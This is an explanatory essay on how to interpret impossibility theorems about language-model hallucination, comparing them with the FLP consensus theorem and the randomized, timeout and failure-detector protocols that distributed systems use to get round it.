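# How practitioners should read impossibility theorems about AI errors

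## What an impossibility theorem says and what counts as an AI error

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. They sometimes produce plausible but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Since 2023, several groups have published proofs that language models must hallucinate under certain assumptions. These results are impossibility theorems, which show that nothing meeting a stated set of assumptions can deliver a stated guarantee.

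Distributed computing, the study of separate computers that work together over a network, has had well-known impossibility theorems since the 1980s. Engineers built dependable networks anyway, mostly by changing one of a theorem's assumptions and accepting the drawbacks. Their experience is a useful guide for anyone deciding what a theorem about hallucination means for a real system.

File compression gives a small example of an impossibility theorem. No program can make every file shorter and always restore the original exactly, and counting proves it. There are eight different files of three bits (a bit is a 0 or a 1), but only seven shorter files: four of two bits, two of one bit, and the empty file. A program that shortens all eight must turn at least two of them into the same file, and then nobody can tell which original to restore. Exact restoration is the assumption, shortening every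 file is the guarantee, and the proof shows that they conflict. Compression programs are still widely used. They let some files grow slightly, which does little harm because the files people keep are full of repetition. Giving up "every file" is a relaxation, a change to one assumption or guarantee that makes the proof no longer apply.

People easily lose sight of a theorem's assumptions. A 1985 theorem concerns consensus, the task of getting several computers to agree on one value although some may fail. In *Distributed Consensus*, the engineer Marc Brooker explains that the theorem means "exactly this problem is impossible in exactly this system model", but practitioners commonly take it to mean that consensus is impossible.

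### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose Model A names the wrong capital for Australia but gives the right boiling point for water, while Model B gets the capital right and the boiling point wrong. Each model gets a question wrong, but they don't both get the same question wrong, so a person who put each question to the model that answers it correctly would never see an error. Whether the models are often wrong depends on how often people ask each one the question it gets wrong.

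Logicians call this the order of quantifiers, the quantifiers being "for every" and "there is". In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) represent the truth by a ground truth function, which gives the one correct answer to every possible question. They prove that for every computable model (any model that a computer could run, given enough time and memory) there is some ground truth function that the model fails to reproduce. They construct the function after the model is fixed, by contradicting the model's answers, and acknowledge in a footnote that different models get different functions.

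*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger version, with a single ground truth on which every computable model errs infinitely often. Even then, no question makes every model err, because for any question that has a right answer, some trivial program prints that answer and nothing else.

These theorems concern whether a model errs at all, not how often. Xu and colleagues define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, it would answer at least one question wrongly. The question can be different at each stage. Because one wrong answer among infinitely many is enough, a model that is wrong once gets the same label as a model that is wrong every time.

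### Worst case and average case

The worst case is the least favourable input or ground truth that the assumptions allow, however improbable. The average case weights each input by its probability. A system's error rates in the two cases can be very different.

Suppose half of all the questions people ask are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. One model answers every question of up to 20 words correctly and gets every longer question wrong. It is wrong on infinitely many questions, and in the worst case it is certain to be wrong, but on average it is wrong about once in a million questions (1 in 2<sup>20</sup>). A second model gets every one-word question wrong and all others right. There are finitely many one-word questions, but they make up half of what people ask, so the second model is wrong about 500,000 times as often as the first.

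Suzuki and colleagues prove that a suitable training method can make the probability of an error as close to zero as one likes, even when every model errs on infinitely many inputs. They assume enough training data of good enough quality and some prior knowledge of how long the inputs tend to be.

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) start from the related observation that a model that gives every possible string of text some positive probability will eventually produce a false one. This hardly matters if the probability is tiny, so they prove a lower bound on the rate of hallucination. Unlike the theorem by Xu and colleagues, theirs concerns how often a model errs when it generates text, and it applies only to models with a statistical property called calibration.

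### How a model learns, and what counts as a hallucination

That statistical property comes from how developers train a model. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that nobody labels the statements in this text as true or false, so the model sees only examples of fluent language. The resulting base model tends to be calibrated, meaning roughly that the probabilities it assigns match how often it is right. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the base model, for instance by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. One aim is to reduce falsehoods, but calibration often suffers. A theorem about calibrated models therefore applies mainly to base models, while the theorem by Xu and colleagues applies to models at any stage of training.

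Informally, a hallucination is a plausible but false statement produced by a language model. When OpenAI staff asked a widely used chatbot for the title of a researcher's doctoral dissertation, it confidently gave three different titles, all wrong. That is clearly a hallucination, but other cases are harder to classify, and each theorem has its own formal definition.

Whether a wrong sum counts as a hallucination can depend on which paper you read. One of the sample questions in the paper by Xu and colleagues asks for the sum of the binary numbers 10 and 11. The correct output is 101, and the paper defines any other output as a hallucination. Kalai and Vempala deal with arbitrary facts, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model couldn't work out from any rule. Because arithmetic follows rules, they see no statistical reason for a model to get it wrong, and they add that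 such mistakes "may not be considered hallucinations at all".

Even an invented citation, which looks like a clearer case, can fall outside some definitions of hallucination. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating* recounts how a judge fined a New York law firm $5,000 over a brief, drafted with ChatGPT, that cited more than six court cases that did not exist. The citations were plausible falsehoods, but some researchers separate intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world. A measurement of intrinsic hallucination would miss the invented cases unless something in the prompt contradicted them.

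An error can count as a hallucination even if the theorem does not predict it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) discuss invented references to books and articles. Their lower bound depends on facts that appear only once in the training data, but most publications appear many times, in reference lists, on home pages and in catalogues, so the bound does not force a model to invent references. They suggest that models may do so because neural networks store titles poorly compared with databases. It would therefore be a mistake to blame the law firm's trouble on this theorem.

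A definition of hallucination can also be so broad that inevitability is easy to prove. *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This* (Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla, 2024) includes misread questions and incomplete answers. Under that definition, an answer that gives one cause of the First World War and omits the others is a hallucination. History teachers routinely give such answers, so a proof that models do too is less alarming than the title suggests.

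### Safety and liveness

Two terms from distributed computing are useful here. Safety is the guarantee that a stated bad event never happens, and liveness is the guarantee that a wanted event eventually happens. (This is a narrower use of "safety" than in "AI safety".) At a crossroads with traffic lights, safety means that crossing roads never have a green light at the same moment, and liveness means that every waiting driver eventually gets one. Lights stuck on red in all directions provide safety but not liveness.

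"Never state a falsehood" is a safety guarantee. Like the stuck red light, a program that answers every question with "I don't know" meets its guarantee, because it never hallucinates. Xu and colleagues point this out, as do Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Any theorem that makes hallucination unavoidable must therefore assume that the model has to do more than stay silent. Xu and colleagues require the model to eventually answer some question from outside its training data. Kalai and colleagues require it to approximate the text it learned from, which a model that always declines to answer fails to do. This requirement is worth looking for early, since it is often the assumption a practitioner can most easily change.

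### How people have read the theorems

Most people met these results through headlines. The subtitle of Scientific American's April 2024 article was milder than its title, saying that some hallucination is inevitable, "But there are ways to minimize it". The article quotes an e-mail in which Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli write that for any model "there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn". It also quotes a sceptic, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati, who thought the proof looked accurate but too broad to explain why particular errors happen. He added that the problem is more widespread than the proof shows, because models also fail on simple requests. A year later, Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) called hallucinations a foundational feature of the technology that some researchers think nobody will ever fully fix. It also accused AI companies of putting speed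 and scale ahead of fixes they could already make.

Research papers also overstate the theorem. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, restates the theorem by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli correctly, but then concludes that current and future models "will always exhibit some form of hallucination". The theorem proves that there is some ground truth function that a given model gets wrong, but it doesn't establish that anyone will ever ask the model questions from that function. The original paper makes the same jump. It argues that the formal world is part of the real world, and concludes that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world".

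OpenAI lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" among common misconceptions, on the grounds that a model can abstain. Kalai and colleagues support this with a counterexample: a database of questions and answers, joined to a calculator, that responds "I don't know" to everything else. Santosh Vempala co-authored that paper and the 2023 theorem, which comes with an explicit warning against reading it as proof that hallucination is inevitable. In November 2026, Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* quoted Vempala as saying, "Hallucinations are inevitable because LLMs are calibrated to a limited dataset." The statements are compatible because Vempala was talking about a calibrated model that has to guess when its data run out, and a model that can abstain does not have to guess. But readers who saw only one of the statements would come away with opposite impressions, depending on which one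 they saw.

Error rates can fall even if they cannot reach zero, and hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, as Kalai and colleagues noted in 2026. Concluding that errors cannot be reduced, and so must be tolerated, is the first of two misreadings of these theorems. Even Xu and colleagues, whose paper has "inevitable" in its title, state that their theorem for all computable models does not apply to a model that can consult an outside knowledge base, because such a model gets information about the truth from a source other than its training examples.

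It is also a misreading to dismiss the theorems as meaningless. Suzuki and colleagues come close to this when they write that inevitability results of the kind Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved "in principle, cannot explain practical issues". They have a strong case about the frequency of everyday errors, but it does not extend to the statistical theorems, which do quantify the error. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Even a pure worst-case theorem can show that a company is wrong to promise correct answers to every possible question, because no program can deliver them. Brooker cites a remark by the computer scientist Nancy Lynch that an impossibility result may make a developer "clarify his/her claims about what the system accomplishes". For example, the database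 with a calculator attached escapes the theorems, but anyone selling it would have to admit that it answers only a fixed list of questions and some arithmetic.

A practitioner with a particular theorem and a particular system should establish, in order, which questions the theorem covers, how large an error it predicts, which goals it shows to be in conflict, which assumption can be relaxed, and what would be lost by relaxing it.

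## The 1985 theorem on consensus and the assumptions its proof uses

When a customer moves money between two accounts, several computers may each have to update a record. All of them must complete the transfer or none can, even if one breaks down partway. At the start of the 1980s, engineers were writing protocols (rules for exchanging messages) to handle this. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, recalls that they argued informally that their protocols were correct. The theorem she published with Michael Fischer and Michael Paterson seemed to imply that the engineers were wrong.

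The task is a form of consensus. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), prove that no deterministic protocol in an asynchronous system can guarantee agreement, validity and termination if even one computer may crash. Each computer starts with a value, 0 or 1, and can later make one irrevocable decision, also 0 or 1. For the bank, 1 might mean recording the transfer and 0 discarding it. The three guarantees are:

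- Agreement: no two computers decide on different values.
- Validity: if all the computers start with the same value, none of them decides on the other one.
- Termination: every computer that doesn't crash eventually decides.

A protocol can easily provide any two of agreement, validity and termination without the third. If every computer always decides 0, only validity fails. If each computer decides the value it started with, only agreement fails. If no computer ever decides anything, only termination fails. Agreement and validity are safety guarantees, and termination is a liveness guarantee.

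The 1985 paper uses even weaker requirements than this list. It is enough that some computer eventually decides and that 0 and 1 are both possible outcomes. Weaker requirements make an impossibility theorem stronger, because a protocol that can't meet them can't meet stricter ones either.

The proof depends on four assumptions:

- The computers are deterministic, so the same starting value and the same messages in the same order always produce the same behaviour.
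- The system is asynchronous, which means that there is no upper limit on how long a message or a computing step may take. There are also no clocks that would allow a timeout, the practice of giving up on a reply after a fixed wait.
- A crash looks the same as slowness. A crashed computer simply stops, and nothing informs the others.
- The protocol has to terminate in every possible run, however improbable.

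The other assumptions make the protocol's task easier. The network delivers every message intact and exactly once, though perhaps late and out of order. A computer can send a message to all the others in a single step. At most one computer crashes, and it never sends misleading messages. The Paper Trail's *A Brief Tour of FLP Impossibility* points out that a task that is impossible under such mild conditions is also impossible when more can go wrong.

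### Two protocols that fail

Suppose three computers, A, B and C, each send their value to the other two, wait until they have all three values, and decide on the majority. This works as long as every computer keeps running. But if C crashes before sending its value, A and B wait forever, and termination fails.

The obvious repair, waiting for only one of the other two values, can break agreement even when no computer crashes. Suppose each computer decides 1 if its own value and the first one it receives are both 1, and 0 otherwise. Let A and B start with 1 and C with 0. If A receives B's value first and C receives A's value first, A decides 1 and C decides 0.

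A better protocol might avoid both problems, so an impossibility proof has to cover every possible protocol, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

### Runs that never reach a decision

A snapshot of the system consists of the contents of every computer's memory at some moment, plus the messages still in transit. A snapshot is open ("bivalent" in Fischer and colleagues' terms) if the system could still decide either 0 or 1, depending on which messages arrive first and whether a computer crashes. If only one outcome remains possible, the snapshot is bound for 0 or bound for 1, even if no computer has enough information to determine this yet.

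Once any computer has decided, agreement rules out the other value, so the snapshot is no longer open. Therefore, if a run stays open forever, no computer ever decides. The proof assumes that some protocol provides all three guarantees, then finds a run of that protocol that stays open forever.

First, the run must start from an open snapshot. The blog Decentralized Thoughts (2019) works through the case of three computers. With the starting values of A, B and C written in order, four of the possible starts are 111, 011, 001 and 000. By validity, 111 is bound for 1 and 000 is bound for 0. If none of the four is open, somewhere in the list a start bound for 1 is next to a start bound for 0. Say these are 011 and 001, which differ only in B's value.

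If B crashes before it sends anything, A and C have to decide without it, because the protocol must terminate despite one crash. A and C are deterministic, hold the same values in both cases and can receive the same messages in the same order, so they make the same decision in both. If they decide 1, then 001 was not bound for 0, and if they decide 0, then 011 was not bound for 1, so one of the two starts was open after all. This step does not involve unlimited delays, and the same argument works for computers that run in synchronised rounds.

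The next step uses the unlimited delays. A hypothetical scheduler chooses which message arrives next and can delay any message for any finite time. The claim is that from any open snapshot, the scheduler can deliver any waiting message, perhaps after some others, so that the resulting snapshot is still open.

Suppose the claim is false for some message *m*. Then delivering *m* always rules out one of the outcomes, no matter when the scheduler does it. Both outcomes were possible at the start, so delivering *m* must lead to 0 at some moments and to 1 at others. Somewhere between those moments is a point where delivering *m* immediately leads to a snapshot bound for 0, say, but delivering one other message *n* and then *m* leads to one bound for 1.

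If *m* and *n* go to different computers, A and B, the system ends up in the same state whichever message is handled first. That state would have to be bound for both 0 and 1, which is a contradiction. This part of the proof uses determinism. It also uses the absence of time limits, which allows the messages to arrive in either order.

If both messages go to the same computer, say A, the order can matter, because A may behave differently depending on which it receives first. But suppose A stops sending messages at this point. B and C can't tell whether it has crashed or is only slow. Because the protocol has to terminate even if A has crashed, they must eventually decide without it. They have received nothing that shows which message A received first, so they decide on the same value in both cases. In one of those cases the snapshot could lead only to the other value, which is again a contradiction,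 so the claim holds.

The scheduler can now keep the protocol undecided indefinitely. It starts from an open snapshot and goes round the computers in turn, delivering the oldest message waiting for each one in a way that keeps the snapshot open. Every message arrives and every computer keeps running, but no computer ever decides. That breaks termination, so no protocol can have all three guarantees.

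No computer crashes in that endless run. The trouble comes from the protocol's obligation to cope with a crash that might have happened.

A simple protocol shows how one computer can end up being the only one with the result. Suppose B proposes 1, C proposes 0, and a coordinator, A, adopts whichever proposal reaches it first. The outcome is open until the first proposal arrives. If A then goes silent, B and C can wait, perhaps forever, or they can pick 0 themselves. But if they pick 0, A may only have been slow, and may have already paid out the money because B's 1 arrived first.

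The version of the proof that Lynch prefers in *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing* (1989) applies to any protocol that works when no computer crashes and has a starting state from which either result is possible. It shows that such a protocol can reach a point where one computer could bring about either result by itself. If that computer then stops, the others cannot reach a result.

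Lynch recalls that some leading researchers couldn't quite believe the theorem and went over the proof several times. Its correctness is no longer in doubt. Bisping, Brodmann and colleagues (2026), in *A constructive proof for FLP*, have checked a later version of the proof by computer. Gafni and Losa (2023), in *Time Is Not a Healer, but It Sure Makes Hindsight 20:20*, found the original proof too technical for teaching and gave a shorter one. Their proof concerns computers that work in lockstep and never crash, except that in each round one of them may fail to send some of its messages. They show that, with three or more computers, this system can solve consensus only if the 1985 system can. So a small amount of message loss in every round can make consensus impossible even without unlimited delay.

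### What remains possible

The theorem gives no estimate of how often a protocol will stall. To stall one, the scheduler has to make the right choice at every step, forever, and delays in real networks aren't arranged to do that. Harvard's lecture notes, *Fischer-Lynch-Paterson impossibility*, explain that the proof shows only that no protocol can cope with every possible crash, which leaves open that a protocol can cope with some. This is a worst-case result, like the theorem by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli about language models. According to a second post by Decentralized Thoughts (2019), some randomized protocols still have an endless run, but its probability is zero.

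The theorem also allows a protocol to keep agreement and validity in every run, so its computers never disagree, if its designers give up the guarantee of termination. *Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (Aspnes, 2020) describes a widely used protocol, Paxos, that does this. With unlucky timing, two computers running Paxos can keep overriding each other's proposals so that neither ever wins a majority. The system is then stuck, but it has not recorded two conflicting decisions. For a bank, a late transfer is usually much better than one that half of the computers have recorded and the other half have discarded.

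Fischer and colleagues observed that the database commit protocols of the time all seemed to have a "window of vulnerability", a period when a delay at one computer could leave all the others waiting indefinitely. Engineers already suspected that such windows were unavoidable, and the theorem confirmed it for every asynchronous commit protocol. An engineer can try to shorten the window, but can't remove it without changing one of the theorem's assumptions.

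The paper ends by saying that its results do not show the problem to be unsolvable in practice. It calls for more realistic assumptions about timing and less strict requirements, such as termination with probability 1.

### What impossibility proofs are for

By 1989 there were so many results of this kind that Lynch surveyed them. She counted more than 100 without searching exhaustively, and found that they all rely on the same idea. If a computer receives the same information in two situations, it behaves the same way in both. An impossibility proof uses two situations that give some computer the same information but require different behaviour. In the consensus proof, A and C cannot tell two such situations apart when B crashes before sending its value.

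In a section headed "What Good Are Impossibility Results?", Lynch admits that they don't seem very useful at first, since they don't let computers do anything new. Their most obvious use is in deciding when to stop looking for an algorithm. She expected most developers to carry on anyway, because they often have some flexibility in their goals rather than out of obstinacy. They may settle for a system that works with high enough probability. One group was surprised to learn from the consensus theorem that their system could not provide a guarantee they had believed it did. They kept the project and corrected their description of what the system did.

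To prove a theorem, people also have to write down assumptions they would otherwise take for granted, and sometimes an assumption that looks like a technicality matters a great deal. Lynch gives an example from her work with Mansour and Fekete on sending messages reliably over an unreliable channel. They proved that a limited stock of labels for the data packets was not enough if the number of packets needed per message, in the best case, stayed below some fixed limit. That condition seemed minor until four other researchers found a protocol that managed with a limited stock of labels by using more and more packets for each successive message. The protocol was far too slow to be practical, but it showed that the theorem was false without the condition.

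### Is the theorem trivial?

The computer scientist Victor Yodaiken thinks the consensus theorem has been badly oversold. In *more on fischer lynch patterson and the parrot theorem* (2016) he calls it a tautology: if you can't tell a dead computer from a slow one, then you can't tell a dead computer from a slow one. In *Mathematics errors in computer science* (2022) he adds that networks without timeouts are rare. In the theorem's model, a computer can't tell a peer that has been silent for a millisecond from one silent for ten years. In practice, engineers choose a time limit, treat any longer silence as a failure and appoint a new coordinator.

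He is right about how people misuse the theorem. His example is an *ACM Queue* article that cites it to support the claim that perfect failure detectors (components that report which computers have stopped) are impossible in a distributed system. That is true in the asynchronous model, but a network with reliable time limits is also a distributed system, and perfect failure detectors are possible there.

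The charge that the theorem is trivial is weaker. Yodaiken describes a problem in which a single "no" vote blocks the transaction. Under that rule, the other computers obviously need to hear from a silent one, because it might be about to vote no. But the theorem covers protocols with any rule, including those that let a majority proceed without the silent computers, and it is much less obvious that those must fail.

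Computers can also complete some closely related tasks without being able to distinguish a dead computer from a slow one. In the same paper, Fischer and colleagues show that consensus is possible if every crash happens before the protocol starts and more than half of the computers are running, even though no computer starts with information about which others are dead. The running computers exchange lists of the computers they have heard from, use these to identify a core group, and apply a fixed rule to the group's starting values.

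Approximate agreement is another such task. The computers start with numbers and only have to finish with numbers that are close together. They can do this in an asynchronous system by repeatedly discarding the extreme values and averaging the rest. Lynch says early work on this problem gave her some sense that exact agreement might be possible too, and she spent time looking for an algorithm. She probably wouldn't have done that if the theorem were a tautology.

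Dolev, Dwork and Stockmeyer gave the most detailed reply in *On the Minimal Synchronism Needed for Distributed Consensus* (1987). They took five features of a system, including whether message delays have a limit and whether messages arrive in the order they were sent, and gave each feature a favourable and an unfavourable setting. For each of the 32 combinations, they worked out how many crashes a consensus protocol could survive.

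Running the computers in lockstep doesn't by itself make consensus possible if even one of them can crash. But if messages arrive in the order in which computers sent them, and a computer can send to everyone in one step, a protocol can reach consensus despite any number of crashes, even with no limit on delays. Each computer sends its value to everyone, itself included, and decides on the first value it receives. The earliest message reaches everyone first, so they all decide on the same value. Computers in this network still can't tell a crashed computer from a slow one, so that can't be the whole explanation for the impossibility.

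Designers can learn from this which assumption they have to add and how much depends on its details. A limit on message delays is enough to survive any number of crashes if a computer can receive a message and broadcast its response in a single step. If it can send to only one other computer per step, and there is no limit on how slowly the computers may run, a protocol can survive one crash but not two. If a computer can also pause for an unlimited time between receiving and sending, no protocol is guaranteed to survive even one crash.

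Yodaiken's own solution adds an assumption of this kind. He acknowledges that a system built on timers can fail when its assumptions about the network are wrong. The results of Dolev and colleagues imply that a limit on network delays may not be enough, so an engineer who relies on a timeout should also ask how long the computers themselves might pause.

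## How distributed systems got round their theorems, and what it cost

Researchers found a way round the consensus theorem almost immediately. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson circulated the theorem as a technical report in 1982 and presented it at a conference in early 1983, two years before the journal version came out. A few months after the conference, Ben-Or (1983), in *Another Advantage of Free Choice*, published a protocol that reaches consensus in the same kind of asynchronous network. He let the computers toss coins and required them to reach a decision only with probability 1, instead of in every possible run.

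### Tossing coins

Suppose there are five computers and up to two of them may crash. Each has a preference, 0 or 1, which at the beginning is its starting value. The protocol runs in rounds of two steps:

1. Each computer sends its preference to all five, including itself, and waits until three preferences have arrived. (Waiting for a fourth could mean waiting forever, since two computers may have crashed.) If all three are the same, the computer proposes that value to everyone. If they differ, it sends everyone a question mark.
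2. Each computer waits until three of these second messages have arrived. If all three propose a value, it decides on that value. If only one or two do, it takes the proposed value as its preference for the next round. If it has received nothing but question marks, it tosses a coin to get its next preference.

With *n* computers, of which up to *t* may crash, each computer waits for *n* − *t* messages in each step. If it receives the same preferred value from more than half of all *n* computers, it proposes that value. It decides on a value after receiving more than *t* proposals for it.

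Say A, B and C start with 1, and D and E start with 0. The preferences of A, B and C reach A first, so A proposes 1. The other four computers each receive a mixture of 1s and 0s and send question marks. A's proposal is among the first three messages to reach A and B, so both keep 1 as their preference, but C, D and E receive only question marks and toss coins. With probability 1/8, all three coins give 1, and all five computers start the second round with 1 as their preference. Any three messages then match, and every computer decides 1. Otherwise the second round may also end without a decision, and some of the computers toss again.

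Unlucky coin flips can delay a decision, but they can't make two computers decide differently. A computer needs three matching preferences to propose a value. Any two groups of three out of five computers share at least one member, which sent the same preference to everyone, so two computers can't propose different values in the same round. If one computer decides 1 after receiving three proposals for it, every other computer still running receives at least one of those proposals, because it waits for three of the five messages. They all therefore enter the next round with 1 and decide 1 in that round.

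The protocol's running time depends on how often the coins match. If all five computers toss, all the coins match with probability 2 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or 1/16. If at least one computer has taken up a proposed value, at most four toss, and their coins all land on that value with probability at least (1/2)<sup>4</sup>, also 1/16. So each round has at least a 1/16 chance of making the preferences unanimous, and once they are, a decision follows in the next round. The chance that the preferences don't become unanimous within 100 rounds is at most (15/16)<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.0016.

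Typical runs are much shorter. Brooker simulated 100,000 runs with five computers and at most one crash, and found the number of rounds surprisingly low. Many runs can finish in the first round because the starting values give one side a clear majority.

The figure of 1/16 assumes that message delays don't depend on the coin tosses. Aguilera and Toueg (2012) drop this assumption in *The correctness proof of Ben-Or's randomized consensus algorithm*. Their scheduler can read every message and every past coin toss before choosing which message to delay. Because the computers go through the rounds at different speeds, it can let some of them toss before it settles which value the others will adopt. Aguilera and Toueg prove that the protocol still terminates with probability 1, but for five computers their proof guarantees only that each pair of rounds succeeds with probability at least 1/1,024.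 On that guarantee alone, it would take about 13,000 rounds to reduce the chance of no decision to 0.0016.

Real performance against such a scheduler may be better, because the proof gives only a lower bound. Aspnes's *Randomized Protocols for Asynchronous Consensus* also points out that natural delays are probably not as bad as the ones this scheduler creates. An attacker who controls part of the network might be able to create delays that bad. Nobody published a full proof covering this case for 29 years, although the protocol was already in textbooks. Earlier proofs assumed fewer crashes or a scheduler that couldn't read the messages.

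Ben-Or's protocol is consistent with the 1985 theorem because some of its runs never end, though their total probability is zero. Aspnes gives a short argument for why such runs must remain. If a randomized protocol finished in every run, a designer could replace its coin flips with a fixed list of results. The protocol would then be deterministic and still finish in every run, which the theorem rules out.

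Designers can't weaken agreement in the same harmless way. If two computers reach conflicting decisions, they do so after a finite number of coin tosses, and any finite sequence of tosses has a positive probability. A protocol that provides agreement with probability 1 therefore provides it in every run. A designer who relaxes agreement has to accept a nonzero chance of conflict.

Protocols that use random coin flips also need a majority of the computers to keep working. Suppose a protocol for four computers had to survive two crashes. Each pair would have to be able to decide without the other pair. If the network delayed every message between the two pairs for long enough, one pair could decide 0 and the other 1.

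### The price of more computers

The same calculation for *n* computers gives a chance of at least (1/2)<sup>*n*−1</sup> per round, which is 1 in 512 for ten computers and 1 in 524,288 for twenty. Ben-Or acknowledged that the expected number of rounds may grow exponentially, but proved that it stays constant if the number of faulty computers is at most a fixed multiple of the square root of *n*. Many coin tosses rarely split exactly evenly, and if few computers are missing, the usual surplus of one value is enough to create a majority.

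Michael Rabin avoided the exponential growth with a shared coin in *Randomized Byzantine Generals* (1983). Every computer uses the same toss, so the results match however many computers there are. The toss can still differ from a value that some computers have already adopted, but only half the time. Rabin's protocol takes an expected four rounds for any number of computers, and it works even if the faulty ones send false messages instead of just stopping.

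In return, it needs a trusted dealer to prepare the coin tosses before the system starts. The dealer splits each result into pieces and distributes them among the computers, so that the faulty ones don't have enough between them to reconstruct it. The working computers release their pieces only after they have exchanged their current values, so nobody can use the result to manipulate the vote. The protocol works only if fewer than a tenth of the computers are faulty, whereas Ben-Or's protocol for crashes allows almost half to fail.

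*Byzantine Generals* also contains a version that always stops after a fixed number of rounds, *R*, but has a probability of up to 2<sup>−*R*</sup> of failing to produce agreement. With 20 rounds, that is about one in a million. Ben-Or made the opposite choice, giving up a guaranteed ending to keep agreement certain. The fixed-round version would suit a system where a late answer does more harm than a very rare conflict.

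A shared coin can't safely replace separate coins in every protocol, though. Aguilera and Toueg put a perfect shared coin into Ben-Or's protocol and found that it could prevent termination. With three computers, one of which may crash, the scheduler can delay one computer until another has tossed the coin for the next round. It then steers the delayed computer to the opposite value, so the preferences differ again. The first toss has a 1/2 probability of letting the scheduler repeat this forever. The problem arises whenever a third or more of the computers may crash and the scheduler can see the coins. An engineer who combines two methods for getting round a theorem needs a proof that the combination works.

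### Giving up on a reply after a while

Most practical systems rely on timeouts. Real networks usually deliver messages within milliseconds but occasionally take far longer, so they fit neither the asynchronous model nor a model with a firm limit on delays. *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, 1988) describes two models that lie between these. In one, a limit on delays exists but is unknown. In the other, the limit is known but holds only after some unknown time.

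Engineers can't solve the problem just by guessing a limit. If the guess is too low, the protocol soon counts every computer as faulty. Since the guarantee of agreement applies only to computers that work correctly, it no longer covers any computer.

Dwork and colleagues instead designed protocols whose computers never disagree, however slow the network is, but which are guaranteed to finish only after the network settles down. They also showed that any protocol that solves consensus in their second model must have this guarantee against disagreement. If its computers could reach conflicting decisions before the network settled down, the network could still settle down immediately after the conflict. The model allows such a run, so the protocol would not solve consensus in that model.

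The network only has to behave well for long enough to finish the protocol. The paper won the 2007 Dijkstra Prize in distributed computing, and the citation published by the conference DISC (2007) credits it with giving practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems".

One drawback of relying on partial synchrony is that it takes more computers. If delays have a known limit that always holds, a consensus protocol can survive any number of crashes, so three computers are enough to survive two. Under partial synchrony, surviving *t* crashes takes at least 2*t* + 1 computers, or five for two crashes. With fewer, two halves of a divided network could reach different decisions.

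### Guessing which computers have crashed

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (1996), moved the timing problem out of the consensus protocol and into a separate component. Each computer has a failure detector that keeps a list of the computers it suspects of having crashed. The lists may be wrong, they may change, and they may differ from one computer to another. Given a working majority, consensus is possible if the detectors meet two conditions:

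- Completeness: from some time on, at least one working computer permanently suspects each crashed computer.
- Accuracy: from some time on, no working computer suspects one particular working computer.

These conditions are weak. The detectors can go on making mistakes forever about every working computer but one. That one is enough, because once the detectors permanently stop suspecting it, it can act as coordinator and collect the votes. The completeness condition keeps computers from waiting forever for a coordinator that has crashed.

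In practice, each computer regularly sends a message to show that it is running. If the message doesn't arrive in time, the receiver adds the sender to its list of computers that may have crashed. If the message arrives late, the receiver removes the sender from the list and allows more time in future. Suppose the timeout starts at one second and doubles after each mistake. If no message takes more than ten seconds, the detector makes at most four mistakes about that computer, because the timeout goes from one second to two, four, eight and then sixteen. The 1985 theorem implies that this method can fail in a fully asynchronous network, where delays may keep growing faster than the timeout.

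If the detectors never meet the two conditions, the protocol may not finish, but its computers never decide on different values. Wrongly suspecting a crash therefore delays the protocol but doesn't corrupt the data. A system called Isis uses a different design, which forces a computer to shut down if the others wrongly suspect it. This means the detector always turns out to be right, but some healthy computers get shut down.

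Designers can also combine failure detectors with random coin flips. The protocol in Aguilera and Toueg (1998), *Failure Detection and Randomization*, is certain to terminate if the detector is accurate, and terminates with probability 1 if it isn't. In the usual case, where nothing crashes and the detector makes no mistakes, it needs only two rounds.

### Paxos and Raft

Harvard's course notes *Failure detectors* describe the protocols of Ben-Or and of Chandra and Toueg as impractical, partly because they send so many messages. But according to the notes, these protocols share many features with Paxos and Raft, which engineers do use.

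*Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001) explains how Paxos prevents conflicting decisions. A server that wants to propose a value first picks a number and sends it to a majority of the servers. Each of them promises to reject proposals with lower numbers and reports the highest-numbered proposal it has already accepted, if any. The proposer must then use the value from the highest-numbered proposal reported to it, or any value it likes if none of them has accepted a proposal. The servers choose a value when a majority accepts the same proposal.

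Suppose servers A, B and C, out of five, accept proposal 1, to make a payment. A then crashes, and E, which has received no messages about proposal 1, starts proposal 2 to cancel the payment. E contacts C, D and itself. C reports that it accepted the payment, so E must propose the payment instead of the cancellation. Any majority E contacts will include A, B or C, so E can't miss the earlier decision.

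The servers elect a leader, and only the leader makes proposals, so that two servers don't endlessly override each other with higher-numbered ones. Lamport notes that, by the 1985 theorem, reliably electing a leader requires either randomness or real time, for example through timeouts. If the election fails and two servers both act as leader, they may delay each other, but the number rule still prevents conflicting decisions.

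Raft uses timeouts and randomness together to elect a leader. The leader regularly sends messages to the other servers, and a server that receives none before its timeout expires stands for election. A candidate needs votes from a majority, so if several servers stand at the same moment, they may split the vote. This can happen repeatedly if their timeouts are all the same, so each server picks its timeout at random, for instance between 150 and 300 milliseconds.

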